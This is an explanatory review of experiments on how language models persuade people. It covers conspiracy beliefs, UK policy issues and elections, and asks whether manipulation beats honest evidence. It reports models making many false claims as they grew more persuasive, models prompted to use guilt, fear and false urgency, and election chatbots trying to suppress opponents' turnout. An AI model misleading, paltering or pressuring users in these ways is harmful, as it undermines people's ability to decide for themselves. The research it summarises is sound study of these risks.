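# Do manipulative tactics outperform honest, evidence-based persuasion by language models?

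## What counts as manipulation, and how studies compare it with honest persuasion

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can change people's opinions in conversation. Researchers have measured this with tens of thousands of participants, on subjects including school taxes, conspiracy theories and sleeping tablets. A further question is whether a model persuades better by lying, misleading or playing on people's emotions, or by giving honest reasons and evidence.

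Some manipulative tactics work better than others, so the question has no simple yes or no answer. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind often found no significant difference in results between a model told to use pressure tactics and one told only to argue for a side. By contrast, in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found that a model arguing for conspiracy theories, nearly all of them false, lost about two-thirds of its effect when instructed to use only accurate claims. A model arguing against the theories lost little, if any, of its effect under the same instruction.

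### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and paltering

The DeepMind experiments use definitions from *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024). The paper defines persuasion as influence on a person's beliefs or actions that the person could, at least in theory, resist. This excludes coercion, which works through threats or incentives nobody could refuse. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence, and it succeeds only if the case holds up when the listener examines it. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to harm the person's decision-making. It can bypass a person's reasoning through influence they never notice, or work against that reasoning by stirring up a feeling that overrides what they have already concluded.

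Deception is a form of manipulation in which someone deliberately causes a false belief. Much manipulation involves no deception. For example, people who sign a petition out of shame may not believe anything false. Paltering means misleading someone with statements that are each true. A car seller is paltering if a buyer asks whether the car has ever had mechanical trouble and the seller answers that it started perfectly in yesterday's frost. This is deception because the seller wants the buyer to believe something false. Costello and colleagues distinguish local truth (whether each claim is accurate) from global truth (whether the conclusion is accurate), and an argument can have one without the other.

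Researchers define "persuasion" differently. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, uses the word only for influence through reasons that people can inspect and reject, and treats manipulation as separate. El-Sayed and colleagues use it for both. Their broader definition fits the experiments better, because a change on an opinion scale looks the same whatever caused it.

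In an invented example, a town is considering a £5 charge for driving into its centre, and a chatbot must persuade a resident who drives to work to support the charge. A neighbouring town already has one. Traffic there fell by 12 per cent in the first year, but most of the drivers then came back, and in the second year traffic was only 3 per cent below its original level.

An honest chatbot gives both figures and argues that 3 per cent is still worth having because the money pays for more buses. The resident can check the numbers and may well decide that £5 a day is too much for so little. A lying chatbot says that traffic fell by 40 per cent. A paltering chatbot mentions the 12 per cent and truthfully adds that the neighbouring town has kept its charge, but leaves out the 3 per cent. The resident wrongly concludes that the charge keeps about one car in eight off the road. A chatbot that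 uses guilt may need no figures. It points out that the commuters' route passes a primary school and tells the resident that anyone who keeps driving after hearing this has put their own convenience above children's lungs.

The guilt version is harder to classify. Exhaust fumes outside a school are a relevant fact, and a resident who feels bad on learning about them isn't reasoning badly. El-Sayed and colleagues accept that good deliberation includes emotion. The accusation makes the message manipulative, because it carries no information about whether the charge works and makes disagreement feel like admitting guilt. El-Sayed and colleagues also concede that the distinction is hard to maintain in practice, giving the example of a fitness coach who cites proven health benefits and shames the client about their body in the same session.

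Experimenters therefore can't sort whole conversations into honest and manipulative ones. Akbulut and colleagues instead looked for eight manipulative cues in messages, meaning recognisable pressure tactics such as appeals to guilt or fear, false promises and false urgency. The language model they used to spot the cues matched expert labels on about 95 per cent of clear examples, but matched human raters on only 57 per cent of a harder set chosen for its borderline cases. Any count of how often a model "manipulates" is therefore uncertain too.

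In this account, harm takes two forms. Process harm is the damage manipulation does to a person's ability to decide for themselves, even when it fails to persuade them. Outcome harm comes from what the person goes on to believe or do, and honest persuasion can cause it too. For example, good arguments for a healthier diet might lead a vulnerable listener into an eating disorder. Akbulut and colleagues used the frequency of manipulative cues as a proxy for process harm, and changes in belief and behaviour as a proxy for outcome harm. Whether manipulation outperforms honesty is a question only about changes in belief and behaviour. A model that used guilt would still cause process harm even if guilt persuaded nobody.

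### The usual experiment and how to read it

In most of the research, a participant rates a statement from 0 to 100, chats with a model instructed to argue for one side, and then rates the statement again. The persuasive effect is how far the conversation moved people toward the model's side. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), probably the largest study of this kind, covers three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. The persuasive conversations lasted seven turns and nine minutes on average.

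A before-and-after difference can mislead because people's ratings drift even when nobody is trying to persuade them. Experiments on conspiracy beliefs, for example, often keep only participants who rate their belief at 50 or higher. Some of those people happened to answer a little high that day, so their next answer will tend to be lower, an effect called regression to the mean. Researchers can measure this drift with a control group that goes through the same steps without the persuasion. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) had some believers discuss their theory with a model that argued against it, while others chatted with a model about something unrelated, such as whether cats or dogs make better companions. Belief fell by 14.6 points after the argument and by 1.4 points after the unrelated chat, so the argument accounts for about 13 points of the drop.

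Control groups differ from study to study, so comparing the results directly is risky. Hackenburg and colleagues used a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Akbulut and colleagues gave their control group information cards to flip over, and the cards favoured one side, so the comparison measures what a chatbot adds to one-sided reading. In their experiments on promoting conspiracies, Costello and colleagues used no control group because earlier work with the same method had found almost no change after an unrelated chat. The omission probably matters little, given the 1.4-point drift in *Just the Facts*.

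One point on the scale is a percentage point, which is not the same as one per cent. If a new prompt lifts the persuasive effect from 8 points to 10, the gain is 2 percentage points, but the relative gain is 25 per cent, which sounds far more dramatic. Simon compares a shift of about 10 points to walking into a bar mildly opposed to beer and walking out lukewarm about it, while still preferring white wine. That shift is an average, so a few people may have changed their minds completely while many hardly moved.

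Researchers usually report a 95 per cent confidence interval with each average, which is roughly the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well. Strictly, if they repeated the experiment many times, about 95 per cent of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true value. When the interval for a difference includes zero, the data are compatible with no difference but don't show that there is none. Most comparisons between chatbot versions in *Just the Facts* could reliably detect only gaps of at least 6 or 7 points, more than half the size of the main effect, so they could have missed a smaller but still useful advantage.

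In the election experiments that Lin, Czarnek and colleagues published in *Nature*, participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025). Tactics that depend on going unnoticed may do worse in such a setting than outside it.

### Four comparisons that are easy to confuse

The most direct way to test the effect of lying is to keep the model's goal fixed and change whether it may lie. In their work on promoting conspiracies, Costello and colleagues let the model lie in some experiments and in another imposed a truth constraint, an instruction to persuade only with accurate claims. The difference between the results estimates the effect of permission to lie. They varied only permission, though, and a model that is allowed to lie may seldom do so. A model may also respond to the truth constraint by abandoning the task. Under the constraint, OpenAI's GPT-4o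 failed to argue for the conspiracy in about 15 per cent of the conversations where it was told to, and these failures account for part of the drop in persuasion.

Telling a model to be truthful does not ensure that it will be. In a commentary on the *Nature* election experiments, quoted by Nature Asia, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai warn of models spreading inaccuracies "even under explicit instructions to remain truthful". A model that says only true things can still palter, which means misleading people with true statements.

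In the same conspiracy experiments, the researchers also compared models that promoted a theory with models that debunked it. Before they introduced the truth constraint, both had permission to lie, so a tie between them is evidence about whether false conclusions are harder to persuade people of than true ones. It doesn't settle whether lying is more persuasive than honesty. Other studies exclude deception from the start. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, a 2026 experiment on economic misconceptions, the researchers told ChatGPT to be as persuasive as possible but not to fabricate evidence or deceive. That was a sensible precaution, but it means the results can't show how deception would have affected ChatGPT's persuasiveness.

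Akbulut and colleagues tested the effect of instructing a model to use psychological tactics. They gave one version of the model a hidden goal and instructions to use particular manipulative cues, and gave another version the same goal without those instructions. If the first version persuades people more, the instructions made a difference. But the cues also appeared in some replies when the model hadn't been told to use them, so the study compares heavier and lighter use of these cues. The second version was also told not to invent misinformation or deceive, and the researchers mention this rule only for that version. A difference in persuasion might therefore reflect looser rules on truth as well as the use of guilt and fear.

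The results also depend on which tactics the researchers tell the models to use. Hackenburg and colleagues had their models try eight strategies, including storytelling and moral reframing (putting an argument in terms of the listener's values). Most people would not call these psychological techniques manipulative. If storytelling persuades less than a recital of facts, we learn little about how well false urgency would have worked.

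Another approach is to forbid the model from using facts. In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues told one version of their chatbot to talk people out of a conspiracy theory without evidence, counterarguments or reasoning, though it could still say that the theory was false. Belief fell by 3.8 points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 6.3), against 10.9 points (8.7 to 13.1) for the ordinary version. This is good evidence that factual argument accounts for most of the chatbot's effect in this setting, but poor evidence about manipulation, because the model without facts relied on stories, metaphors and appeals to empathy, which are mostly harmless. The experiment also leaves open whether the facts had to be true, since a model arguing against a false theory has plenty of true ones available.

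Finally, researchers can let the models talk and check the accuracy of their claims afterwards. Hackenburg and colleagues did this for 466,769 claims, using language models and professional fact-checkers. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reported that GPT-4o's accuracy dropped from roughly 80 per cent to 60 per cent when its prompt called for facts and evidence instead of other tactics, and that prompts of this kind were also the most persuasive. This doesn't show that the false claims did the persuading, because nobody gave some listeners true claims and others false ones while keeping everything else equal. The errors may have been a by-product of the model trying to give more facts than it could get right.

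The drop in accuracy also shows why "evidence-based" and "honest" need separate treatment. An argument is evidence-based in form if it offers figures, studies or dated events. Its honesty depends on whether those things are true and add up to a fair picture. GPT-4o offered evidence, as its prompt asked, but about two in five of its claims were wrong. In the invented town, the chatbot that made up a 40 per cent fall in traffic was also offering evidence in this sense. A chatbot that admitted to having no figures and argued that quiet streets are worth paying for would have been honest without offering any. A resident on the way to work would find a fall of 40 per cent no less plausible than one of 12 per cent. As Costello and colleagues point out, people can't check the truth of claims in the middle of a conversation.

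## How large amounts of factual argument change opinions

In experiments that Hackenburg and colleagues published in *Science* in December 2025, language models changed people's opinions most when the prompt asked for facts and evidence, and prompts that produced more factual claims tended to be more persuasive. These findings conflict with the view of many political psychologists, who have doubted that facts do much to change people's minds. They argue that people reason in defence of their own political group, so stories or appeals to the listener's values should persuade better than statistics.

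A claim counted as factual here if someone could check it, whether or not it was true, so this result doesn't necessarily favor honest persuasion.

### Eight ways to ask a model to persuade

The three experiments ran between December 2024 and May 2025. The researchers recruited 42,357 different people through Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in studies. Many took part in more than one experiment, so the figure of 76,977 participants counts them more than once.

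Each participant received a political issue at random and wrote a short explanation of their view before the conversation, which could last from two turns to ten. Hackenburg and colleagues also chose at random which of eight prompts the model received. The plainest just told it to be as persuasive as it could. Another asked for plenty of high-quality facts and evidence. The other six were:

- storytelling, with personal experiences and vivid narratives
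- deep canvassing, a doorstep campaigning technique in which the persuader draws out the other person's views and listens before arguing
- moral reframing, which ties the stance to the listener's own values
- social norms, which means pointing out that other people, especially similar ones, agree
- debate, a mixture of rhetorical devices taken from speeches in the UK Parliament
- a combined prompt that described all of these strategies and let the model use any or none

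The plain prompt, which simply told the model to be persuasive, moved people 8.34 points relative to the control group. The information prompt moved them 10.60 points, or 27 per cent more. Averaged across the experiments, the information prompt's advantage over the plain prompt was 2.29 points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.84 to 2.75), compared with 1.37 points for the next-best prompt. The moral reframing and deep canvassing prompts both did significantly worse than the plain prompt.

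The researchers assigned prompts at random, so we can be confident that asking for information caused the gain. It's less clear what the poor results for the other techniques mean. Deep canvassing depends on the feeling that another person is listening, and people may not get that feeling from a machine. A model asked for personal experiences has none of its own to share. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that these techniques may be at a particular disadvantage when an AI uses them, and say their evidence doesn't show they are weak in general.

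Personalisation also had less effect than many people had feared. In some conversations the researchers gave the model the participant's starting opinion and reasons, and in some versions also details such as age, education and party. This added 0.43 points on average across all methods (0.22 to 0.64), and no single method added more than 1 point. The information prompt added about five times as much without using any personal details about the participant.

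### What a count of claims can explain

To find out why the information prompt worked, the researchers measured information density, the number of fact-checkable claims a model makes per conversation. GPT-4o identified the claims in every message. Two professional fact-checkers did the same for a sample of 198 messages, and their counts correlated strongly with GPT-4o's (0.87 out of a maximum of 1).

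Hackenburg and colleagues then averaged the number of claims and the participants' final opinions for each prompt, and fitted a line through the averages. Each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion (0.23 to 0.38). The March 2025 version of GPT-4o, one of the most persuasive models in the study, made more than 25 claims per conversation with the information prompt and fewer than 10 with the others.

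The correlation between claims and persuasion was 0.77, but its 95 per cent interval runs from 0.09 to 0.99 because there were only eight prompts to compare, repeated over four sets of conversations. It is therefore fairly certain that prompts that produced more claims tended to be more persuasive, but claims might account for nearly all of the difference in persuasion between prompts or hardly any of it.

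A second analysis compared every combination of model, training method, prompt and personalisation in the study. The number of claims alone predicted 44 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness between these combinations, and 75 per cent among commercial models such as GPT-4o and Grok-3. These percentages don't explain why participants who talked to the same version of the chatbot changed their opinions by different amounts.

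The main weakness of the argument that information density drives persuasion is that the researchers did not randomise the number of claims by itself. A prompt that asks for evidence probably also changes how long, specific and confident-sounding the replies are. A model that is good at arguing may also make both more claims and better ones, so the effect of their quality could be mistaken for an effect of their number.

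One of the study's results suggests that something like this happened. For some open-source models, the researchers added a reward model, a second model that scored at least 12 candidate replies at each turn by how likely they were to change the listener's mind. The chatbot then sent the top-scoring reply. Persuasion rose by 2.32 points, and the number of claims rose by 1.15 per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, the extra claims would account for about 0.35 points, or roughly a seventh of the gain. The 0.30 figure comes from comparing prompts and may not apply exactly to reward models, but it would have to be several times larger to explain the whole gain. Most of the gain probably came from the content of the replies rather than the number of claims.

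### Taking the facts away

In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues tested whether facts do the persuading by barring one version of a chatbot from using evidence or reasoning. That version had about a third of the ordinary chatbot's effect on conspiracy beliefs. The ban worked, with the restricted version making an average of 0.7 specific empirical claims per conversation, against about 13 in the other versions. Among participants who started above the midpoint of the belief scale, 16.5 per cent ended below it after talking to the ordinary chatbot, compared with 5.7 per cent after talking to the restricted one.

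However, the ban covered reasoning as well as facts, so the chatbot couldn't point out a contradiction or offer another explanation for something the participant found suspicious. In 91 per cent of its opening messages, it asked the participant to think about the people affected by the events, such as the victims of the September 11 attacks. The experiment shows that a persuader with no reasons to offer does badly but, as Costello and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't show how much of the loss came from missing facts and how much from missing logic.

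Another version of the chatbot kept the evidence but had to be as brief as it could while still persuading. This cut the average conversation from 1,226 words to 588, and the number of factual claims from 26.2 to 17.7. Belief fell by 13.8 points, compared with 10.9 for the ordinary chatbot, though the difference could easily be chance. The model had mostly dropped the friendly material, such as sympathetic remarks and talk of shared values, and kept the rebuttals. A version told to inform people rather than persuade them was also much less chatty, and it lowered belief by 11.6 points, so warmth doesn't seem to have contributed much to the effect.

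The result for the brief chatbot counts against the idea that volume matters. If each claim added 0.30 points, as in the political experiments, removing 8.5 claims should have reduced the effect by about 2.6 points. The conspiracy experiment could easily have missed a difference that small, so merely finding no loss would have been weak evidence. But after adjusting for people's starting beliefs, the brief version did 2.7 points better, and the 95 per cent interval, from 1.5 points worse to 6.9 points better, excludes a loss of 2.6 points.

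The amount of evidence might matter less for conspiracy theories than for politics. Someone who believes the Moon landings were faked may rest that belief on a few puzzles, such as why the flag seemed to stand out without wind. The chatbot can resolve that puzzle by explaining that a horizontal rod held up the top of the flag. But no single fact settles a political question such as whether taxes should rise. Participants had also explained their reasons before the conversation, so the chatbot knew which evidence it had to answer. Costello and colleagues suggest that the right counterevidence may matter more than the amount.

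Their analysis of the chatbots' messages fits this suggestion. They had GPT-4o rate the opening messages for 16 persuasion strategies, which they grouped into five broader ones. More factual rebuttal was associated with larger falls in belief, about 4.9 points for each standard deviation (a measure of the typical spread between messages). Citing sources and experts was associated with a further fall of 3.2 points. The estimates for rapport, storytelling and appeals to empathy were near zero. This is weaker evidence than the comparison between versions, because the chatbot may have used more evidence against theories that were easier to refute.

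### Persuading voters without facts

Elections are a harder test for factual arguments because people choosing a candidate may care more about character and loyalty than about evidence. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments conducted before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, along with one on a state ballot measure.

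In the US experiment, 2,306 people first named the policy issue or personal quality that mattered most to them and explained why. They then exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The model could search the internet, and its prompt called for a positive, respectful and fact-based approach. According to the supplementary material from Lin and colleagues, the researchers told these participants beforehand that the AI was neutral and revealed its instructions only in the debriefing. Participants therefore had less reason to be on their guard than Nature Asia implied when it reported that they knew the AI would try to persuade them.

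Participants rated their preference from 0 (strong support for Harris) to 100 (strong support for Trump). After the conversations, those who had talked to the pro-Trump model were 2.9 points closer to Trump than those who had talked to the pro-Harris model (2.0 to 3.7), adjusting for their initial ratings. This gap combines the effects of two opposing chatbots, so each one moved people by less than 2.9 points on average. The figures in the *Science* study compare one chatbot with a control group, so comparing them directly with the 2.9-point gap would overstate the election chatbots' relative persuasiveness.

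The gap between the opposing models was much wider in the other two countries. It reached 10.0 points in Canada, where 1,530 people talked to a model supporting Mark Carney or Pierre Poilievre, and 9.9 points in Poland, where 2,118 people talked to one supporting Rafał Trzaskowski or Karol Nawrocki. Some of the models in these experiments were also not allowed to use facts. This narrowed the gap by 5.9 points in Canada (2.5 to 9.3), to about 4 points, and by 7.7 points in Poland (3.7 to 11.8), to about 2.

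Here too, the prompt banned facts, reasoning and critical thinking. One pro-Carney model compared him to a captain steering a ship through rough water, and then to a gardener who knows how to keep a garden healthy. Neither comparison would help a voter who wanted to know what Carney planned to do about the cost of living. The experiment shows that specific, reasoned argument persuades better than vague praise. Lin and colleagues didn't test it against a skilled campaigner's appeals to voters' anger or fear, which would be harder to beat.

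Other changes to the prompt made less difference. In Poland, a model that gave everyone the same general case, ignoring their individual concerns, did 1.6 points worse than the ordinary version, and a model given no advice on style or strategy did 1.8 points worse. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the confidence intervals included losses of about 6 points.

The largest effects came from a ballot question in Massachusetts on legalising psychedelic drugs. Among people without a strong view, those who talked to a model arguing for legalisation ended up 22.7 points more supportive than those who talked to a model arguing against it. Strong opponents moved 14.8 points towards legalisation, compared with a control group of opponents who discussed whether cats are better than dogs. The sample was small, at about 500 people. Still, if information persuades, the effects should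 be larger here than in the presidential race, because a model can tell people more about a subject they haven't followed. Most Americans had heard a great deal about Trump and Harris by late 2024, but few can have known much about a proposed advisory board for psychedelics.

The US models' second task was to raise turnout among their own candidate's supporters and lower it among the opponent's. They could tell an opposing voter, for example, that one vote wouldn't change the outcome. Supporters who talked to a model on their own side became slightly more likely to say they would vote, by 2.4 points among Harris supporters and 2.6 among Trump supporters. The attempts to discourage opponents had no significant effect.

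Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary published alongside the experiments, highlight an analysis of 27 strategies the models used. Supplying facts was one of the strongest predictors of a change in preference. Emotional appeals and explicit calls to vote were less common and less persuasive. As with the conspiracy messages, the strategies were not randomly assigned, and the models may have used the rarer ones only in difficult conversations. Vargiu and Nai add that about a third of the US effect remained a month later.

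The models were also less accurate when arguing for some candidates than for others. Lin and colleagues had an AI model with internet access rate the accuracy of every message from 0 to 100. Messages from the pro-Trump model scored 22.5 points lower than messages from the pro-Harris one. With the ordinary prompt, the model supporting the right-leaning candidate also scored about 2 points lower in Canada and about 6 points lower in Poland. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the two sides of the psychedelics question. To test whether the US gap was specific to one model, the researchers had 12 others write opening replies to 400 of the participants. All 12 were less accurate when arguing for Trump, by 49 points on average.

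These scores should be interpreted with some care because the rating model marked messages down for bias as well as for errors. It gave 0 out of 100 to a paragraph praising Harris for her transparency and to one praising Trump for his integrity, though both are largely matters of opinion. However, the researchers also showed 80 of the ratings to about 800 people, split almost evenly between Democrats and Republicans, and on average the group agreed with every rating.

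The less accurate model was still persuasive. The share of participants intending to vote for Trump rose by 1.4 percentage points after they talked to the pro-Trump model, and the share intending to vote for Harris rose by 2.1 points after they talked to the pro-Harris model. The intervals around these estimates overlapped. These results don't show that accuracy makes no difference, because the candidates had different records to defend and different voters to win over.

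### Slowing the model down to human speed

The best evidence that volume matters comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which compared AI with people who persuade professionally or competitively. Humans and models argued for the same positions on ten UK policy issues, while a control group chatted with a model about something non-political. The AI received the prompt that had worked best in the *Science* study, an instruction to provide information.

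The AI was more persuasive than every group of humans. It moved people 8.2 points further than ordinary survey participants did, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers from a UK fundraising firm. It also moved them 4.6 points further than the strongest human group, 56 competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international tournament and included four world champions. The debaters voted on which issues everyone would argue about, spent about eight paid hours on research and could win up to £1,000.

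The debaters were at a disadvantage because they had to type. They took around 95 seconds to write a message of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. So in a second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues limited one version of the AI to about 55 words per message and added a delay of about 92 seconds. This version made about 12 fact-checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points (2.8 to 5.5).

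Slowing the AI eliminated its lead over coached debaters. Of the original debaters, 43 had returned after about eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. The slowed AI and the coached debaters performed equally well, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (1.7 points worse to 1.6 points better). The full-speed AI still beat the same debaters by 4.1 points, so coaching alone had not closed the gap.

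This comparison is stronger than the one between prompts in the *Science* study, because the slowed and full-speed versions had the same goal and strategy and the researchers assigned people to them at random. People also talked to the slowed version for about as many turns (6.4 against 6.5), which rules out participants leaving early as the explanation. But the number of claims wasn't the only difference between the versions. Participants using the slowed version had to wait a tedious minute and a half for each short reply, and the replies had less room to explain anything.

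When the AI was slowed, participants' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points on a 100-point scale. Their ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the chat fell by 6 or 7. These ratings suggest that the loss of information was the bigger change, as the researchers had predicted, but people also liked the conversation less, which may explain some of the 4.2 points.

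The researchers also compared all 13 groups of human and AI persuaders in the first two experiments. The average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in how persuasive the groups were, and after adjusting for this number, the AI had no significant advantage over humans. They measured claims on a logarithmic scale, so going from 5 claims to 10 was associated with the same gain in persuasion as going from 20 to 40. Each extra claim was therefore associated with a smaller gain.

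Diminishing returns reduce the conflict with the conspiracy study but don't remove it. If tripling the number of claims from 12 to 37 adds 4.2 points, then on this scale cutting claims from 26 to 18 should reduce the effect by about 1.5 points. That is about the largest reduction consistent with the results for the brief chatbot. The calculation is rough because the two research teams counted claims with different models and instructions, and the subjects were different.

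The debaters' own claims are harder to fit into this pattern. After coaching, they made about 1.6 more claims per conversation, a rise of 54 per cent, which implies a total of only four or five. Yet they were as persuasive as the slowed AI, which made about 12. Thirteen groups can lie close to a line on average even when two of them are far from it. Perhaps the debaters chose their claims better, or perhaps people gave them credit for something that a count of claims leaves out.

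### Why more claims might persuade

Hackenburg and colleagues offer three explanations for the link between claims and persuasion, and say they can't distinguish between them with their data. To see how the explanations differ, suppose the chatbot makes 30 claims to the commuter in the invented town in favour of the £5 driving charge, about bus times, air quality, shop takings, ambulance delays and so on.

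One possibility is that each claim shifts opinion slightly and the shifts add up. No single benefit is enough to change the commuter's mind, but many together can be. A person who updates sensibly on evidence would respond this way, as long as the claims are true and reasonably independent of one another. Further claims would have less effect as they began to overlap, because a fourth statistic about bus times adds little information to the first three.

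Alternatively, one claim may produce nearly all of the change in opinion while most of the others have no effect. The commuter might be unmoved by the claims about buses and shops, but be persuaded on reading that ambulances now cross the neighbouring town four minutes faster, because they have an elderly parent who lives in the centre. A chatbot that makes 30 claims is more likely to include the one that matters to a given reader than a chatbot that makes five. This would explain why the conspiracy chatbot was no less persuasive when it was brief, since it already had information about which points the believer found convincing. It would also explain how a good debater could persuade people with only four or five claims.

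But in the *Science* study, telling the model about the listener in advance added less than half a point, even though some models were given the participant's stated reasons. It should have helped a lot if persuasion depended only on finding the right claim for each listener. The models may have used the information poorly, or people may not know beforehand what will persuade them. People may also differ less than this explanation assumes, so that the same few arguments work on nearly everyone.

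The remaining possibility is that the number of claims is itself persuasive. The commuter can't weigh 30 claims during a chat, so they see that the chatbot has an answer for everything and conclude that the case for the charge must be strong. This shortcut is often sensible, because someone who knows a lot about a subject is more likely to be right about it than someone who knows nothing. It works badly with a language model, which can produce 30 claims for either side in a few seconds.

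Only some of these explanations describe rational persuasion. If people weigh the claims, or respond to one that bears on something they care about, the chatbot is giving them reasons. If they respond to the number of claims, it is exploiting a mental shortcut, which El-Sayed and colleagues count as manipulation when it is likely to harm the person's decision-making. This could happen even if every claim were accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that the full-speed AI's long, instant replies may also have given people less chance to think of objections than the debaters' short, slow ones did.

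People said they learned more from the full-speed AI and found its arguments stronger, but someone impressed by quantity would probably say the same, so these ratings don't settle whether volume itself persuaded them. A better test would vary the number and quality of the claims separately. One group might read a chatbot's 12 best claims, and another the same 12 mixed with 25 weak or repetitive ones, with replies of equal length and speed for both. If the padding made the chatbot noticeably more persuasive, that would be strong evidence that people were responding to volume as a signal. None of these experiments made this comparison.

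## Why more persuasive models made more false claims

The results on volume did not depend on whether the claims were true. Hackenburg and colleagues checked the claims from the *Science* experiments and found that the most persuasive models and prompts also tended to make the largest share of false claims. They describe this as a potential tradeoff between persuasiveness and accuracy. The false claims look more like a by-product of the extra factual claims than the cause of the persuasion. But hardly any of the models were told to lie, so the results can't show how well deliberate lying works.

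### Scoring 466,769 claims

The models sent 668,823 messages, far too many for people to check, so GPT-4o extracted the claims. It was instructed to skip common knowledge and to include each claim's place, date and source, so that someone could check the claim without seeing the conversation. In the invented town, "traffic fell by 12 per cent" would have needed the town's name and the year.

Another version of GPT-4o, which could search the web, then rated each claim from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate) and cited its sources. The average score was 77, and 81 per cent of claims scored above 50, the threshold Hackenburg and colleagues used to count a claim as accurate.

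The fact-checkers who counted the claims in 198 of the messages also rated the accuracy of those claims. Their average scores correlated with the model's at 0.84 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.79 to 0.88). That is good agreement, but it probably slightly overstates the method's reliability, because the researchers chose messages that ranged from wholly false to wholly true, and raters agree more easily about extremes than about a typical batch of mostly accurate claims. All 198 messages also came from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The scoring may be less reliable for models that make more obscure claims, which are harder to confirm with a web search.

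A high correlation also doesn't rule out a scorer that is consistently too harsh or too lenient, because marking every claim 10 points too low would leave the correlation unchanged. Comparisons between prompts are therefore safer than the absolute percentages, and comparisons within one experiment are safer than comparisons between experiments. GPT-4.5, for example, was 70 per cent accurate in the second experiment and 81 per cent in the third.

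### What each method did to accuracy

The information prompt, which asked for facts and evidence, lowered accuracy in all four models in the third experiment. Each cell in the table shows the average for the other seven prompts, followed by the figure for the information prompt.

| Model | Claims per conversation | Share of claims accurate | Persuasive effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 2.9 → 10.9 | 90% → 84% | 8.5 → 10.4 |
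| GPT-4.5 | 8.3 → 22.3 | 82% → 72% | 10.5 → 15.5 |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 9.4 → 27.8 | 78% → 62% | 11.8 → 15.4 |
| Grok-3 | 13.0 → 35.3 | 73% → 45% | 9.0 → 11.8 |

The number of accurate claims rose even though their share fell. Multiplying the columns gives a rough count for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o. It made about 17 true claims and 10 or 11 false ones per conversation with the information prompt, compared with about 7 true and 2 false with the other prompts. Because people heard more of both with the information prompt, this comparison can't show which kind of claim persuaded them.

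The same arithmetic suggests that the more claims a model added, the less accurate the additions were. The older GPT-4o added about 8 claims per conversation, of which roughly 83 per cent were accurate. GPT-4.5 added 14, at 66 per cent. The newer GPT-4o added 18, at 54 per cent, and Grok-3 added 22, at 28 per cent. We would expect this if a model can reliably get only a limited number of facts right on a subject and makes more mistakes once it goes beyond them.

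The prompt's instructions to concentrate on new information that the user probably didn't know, and to cite specific studies, may also have contributed to the false claims. Language models often make mistakes with obscure facts and citations, so accuracy might have fallen less if the models had been instructed to give the same number of well-known facts.

With the same prompts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was also 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the difference to post-training, the later stage of training in which a developer shapes how a model behaves, though they couldn't see what OpenAI had changed. The newer version made about three times as many claims even without the information prompt, so this may be the same pattern, in which a model makes more claims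 and gets more of them wrong.

Accuracy fell much less when a reward model chose the replies. In the open-source models, this method raised persuasion by 2.32 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. In the third experiment's commercial models, it raised persuasion by 0.80 points with no clear loss of accuracy. The estimated fall was 0.3 percentage points, with an interval from a fall of 1.1 to a rise of 0.5.

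Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples, instead made models more accurate. The researchers trained open-source Llama models on about 9,000 conversations that had persuaded people more than expected for the issue and the person. The share of accurate claims rose by 4.9 percentage points, but persuasion rose by only 0.26 points, which could easily be due to chance. The gain in accuracy probably came from the choice of examples. Most of the conversations available for training came from GPT-4o, which was about 85 per cent accurate in the first experiment, compared with 74 per cent for the largest Llama model.

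Fine-tuning on persuasive text can work in other circumstances. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues had 835 Americans read texts on ten issues, such as whether the penny should stay in circulation. The researchers first trained a small Llama model on conspiracy websites, to stop it refusing requests to be persuasive, and then trained it on persuasive arguments. Adding the second step increased attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations. Further training on pairs of stronger and weaker arguments added almost nothing.

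However, a model that has just been trained to imitate conspiracy websites has a lot of room to improve. GPT-4's texts also changed attitudes no more than a neutral text did, which is surprising given the other research and suggests the experiment was a poor setting for persuasion. Dalmiere and colleagues measured only attitude change, so the trial can't show whether the gain came with a loss of accuracy.

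The clearest exception to the tradeoff is model size. Hackenburg and colleagues gave open-source models of different sizes the same conversational training. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to build a model was associated with about 1.8 points more persuasion and 5 percentage points more accurate claims. Commercial models didn't follow this pattern. GPT-4.5 was more persuasive than GPT-3.5, released more than two years earlier, but its share of inaccurate claims was 13 percentage points higher.

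### How the reward model chooses a reply

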